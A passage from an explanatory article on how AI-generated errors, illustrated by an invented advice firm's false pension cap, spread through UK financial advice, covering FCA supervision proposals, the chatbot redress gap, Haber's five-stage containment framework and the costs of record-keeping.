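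Mills finds that both regimes work well when AI assists a person who makes the decision. They are harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, or acts while a person only monitors it. By that test, the invented firm has no regulatory problem, since its tool only drafts letters and an adviser signs each one. The rules make clear who is responsible for the false cap, but knowing that doesn't help anyone notice the error.

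Firms that responded to the review wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps when AI does more of the work. They did not ask for a different accountability regime. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, and to review within three to six months which activities need its authorisation.

The FCA responded in October 2026. It is incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work and plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said it would not press for new legislation on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

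### Supervision across firms

Mills recommends that the FCA consider using AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, to find patterns that no single firm can see. Software would combine data on complaints, prices and customer outcomes, look for firms that depend on the same model, and flag unusual patterns. AI agents could also sort firms' submissions, test their evidence and draft requests for information. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene.

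Suppose 20 firms share the false cap for 26 weeks and 1% of the 3,120 affected clients complain. Each firm would receive one or two complaints, while the regulator could see about 31 about the same pension rule. It could do so only if the firms described their complaints in a comparable way, and Mills accepts that the model depends on timely, structured data. Clients would also complain only after their tax bills arrived, so the system would shorten the long delay but not remove it.

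Mills suggests a phased start, with simpler systems and more time for small firms. The review also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking if the FCA sets its thresholds badly.

| Source | Status | Relevance to a repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokerage firms | Requires a reasonable system of supervision |
| FINRA's annual reports | Guidance | Suggest logs, version tracking and human checks |
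| Consumer Duty | Binding on UK financial firms | Requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes |
| Senior Managers Regime | Binding on UK financial firms | Requires named managers to take reasonable steps |
| FCA examples of good and poor practice | Guidance | May clarify what reasonable steps are |
| Monitoring across firms | Proposal by Mills | Could reveal an error that several firms share |

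### When the adviser is a chatbot

None of these duties helps someone who gets the wrong cap from a general-purpose chatbot. That person has no regulated adviser, no client file and usually no formal redress. The company behind the chatbot may correct its model and may hold a record of the conversation. But it doesn't know whether the user acted on the answer or what the user lost, and it has no adviser's duty to find out.

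The gap exists because UK financial regulation applies to particular activities that firms carry on as a business. Mills explains that a general-purpose tool can shape a person's decision without clearly falling under one of those activities. Consumer protection law may provide redress, but how well it works depends on the circumstances. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told the review about people who had already made poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers.

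In Yonder's survey, only 40% of people correctly recognised that they had no formal recourse. Those who already used AI for their finances were no better informed, at 39%, but more of them were wrongly confident that they were protected. Among these users, 41% chose a protection that doesn't exist and 20% said they didn't know, compared with 21% and 39% of the whole sample.

The FCA has urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbot guidance clearer. That might correct some false beliefs about redress, but it is less likely to make people check the answers. Haber cites research showing that users routinely ignore general warnings, especially when the text looks professional.

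### Haber's five stages

Haber proposes a framework for interrupting AI errors as they spread through professional work. He adapts it from computer security, where planners assume some attacks will succeed and prepare to limit the damage.

Prevention means improving models, their data and their retrieval so that fewer errors occur. Containment means catching an error after the model produces it but before anyone uses it. Haber suggests adding warnings about the specific risk and asking professionals to confirm that they have checked the text against a reliable source. He cites an experiment in which highlighting possible errors helped people find more errors, but they still found only 54% of the omissions, and investigating inaccuracies made the task take up to 61% longer.

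Control applies after the error has entered someone's work but before an institution has accepted it as correct. At this stage, Haber wants targeted reviews, such as requiring finance professionals to document how they verified AI research before making a recommendation. Mitigation begins after the error has influenced decisions, and a look-back review is part of this stage. For mitigation, Haber would add error tracking to systems that professionals already use, including financial compliance databases.

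To learn from failures, professional licensing boards would update their guidance on AI every two years, and a national clearinghouse would collect anonymous reports of errors, as aviation does with safety incidents. If one firm reported the false cap, the other 19 could check their own letters the same week.

The case for regulating how far an error spreads is that most existing penalties concern one professional's misconduct in one piece of work. Haber argues that by the time someone sues, the error has already reached other people. A standard that counted only wrong letters would also treat a firm that sent 156 letters with unrelated errors the same as a firm that sent the same false cap 156 times. The second firm could have prevented 150 of its errors by finding the cap in the first week, so a rule about how quickly firms trace and correct shared errors would affect it much more than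 a limit on total errors would.

There is much better evidence that errors are copied within one firm than between institutions, so the case for requiring each firm to trace its own errors is stronger than the case for a national clearinghouse. A clearinghouse would still help to show how often errors spread from one firm to another.

### Cost, access and the case for existing duties

Haber accepts that requiring human verification in every profession would be impractical, and that too many warnings could put people off useful tools. Keeping records takes less time than checking. In the invented firm's case, full records save about 2,500 hours compared with keeping only the letters. If an error like this happens once in five years, the saving averages 500 hours a year, or three minutes for each of the firm's 10,000 plans. Software that saves prompts and documents automatically should take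 much less staff time than that. However, the records add a risk of theft, because they store clients' financial details in one more place.

Detailed logging rules would bring less benefit to a small firm, while some of the cost of setting up the system would be the same. Three advisers with 450 clients would produce about 230 plans in 26 weeks and could read them all in about 115 hours. Only about seven of those clients would have the false cap.

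Stricter rules could also reduce access to advice. If they raise the price of a plan, some people will go without one, and others will ask a chatbot and have no redress if its advice is wrong. That is a reason to begin with cheap measures such as automatic logs, and to limit any requirement for full human checks to advice that could cost a client a lot.

To counter excessive caution, Haber proposes a "safe harbour" that would shield professionals from liability for certain AI errors if they had followed the latest guidance. For advice firms, it would need to leave them liable for compensation, or the 31 clients who overpaid would bear the whole £187,200 themselves. It could still protect a careful firm from fines.

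Existing duties may already be enough for advice firms. The Consumer Duty applies to a false pension cap whether a person or a model wrote it, and the SEC obtained money for Betterment's clients without any special law on AI. However, general duties don't specify which records a firm should keep about its AI tools. A firm may discover only during its first look-back review that it kept too few, and the FCA could address this with guidance.

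Guidance to regulated firms would not help people who rely on chatbots. The Treasury, not the FCA, defines which activities need authorisation, so closing that gap would probably take the kind of legislative change the FCA has said it will not seek.
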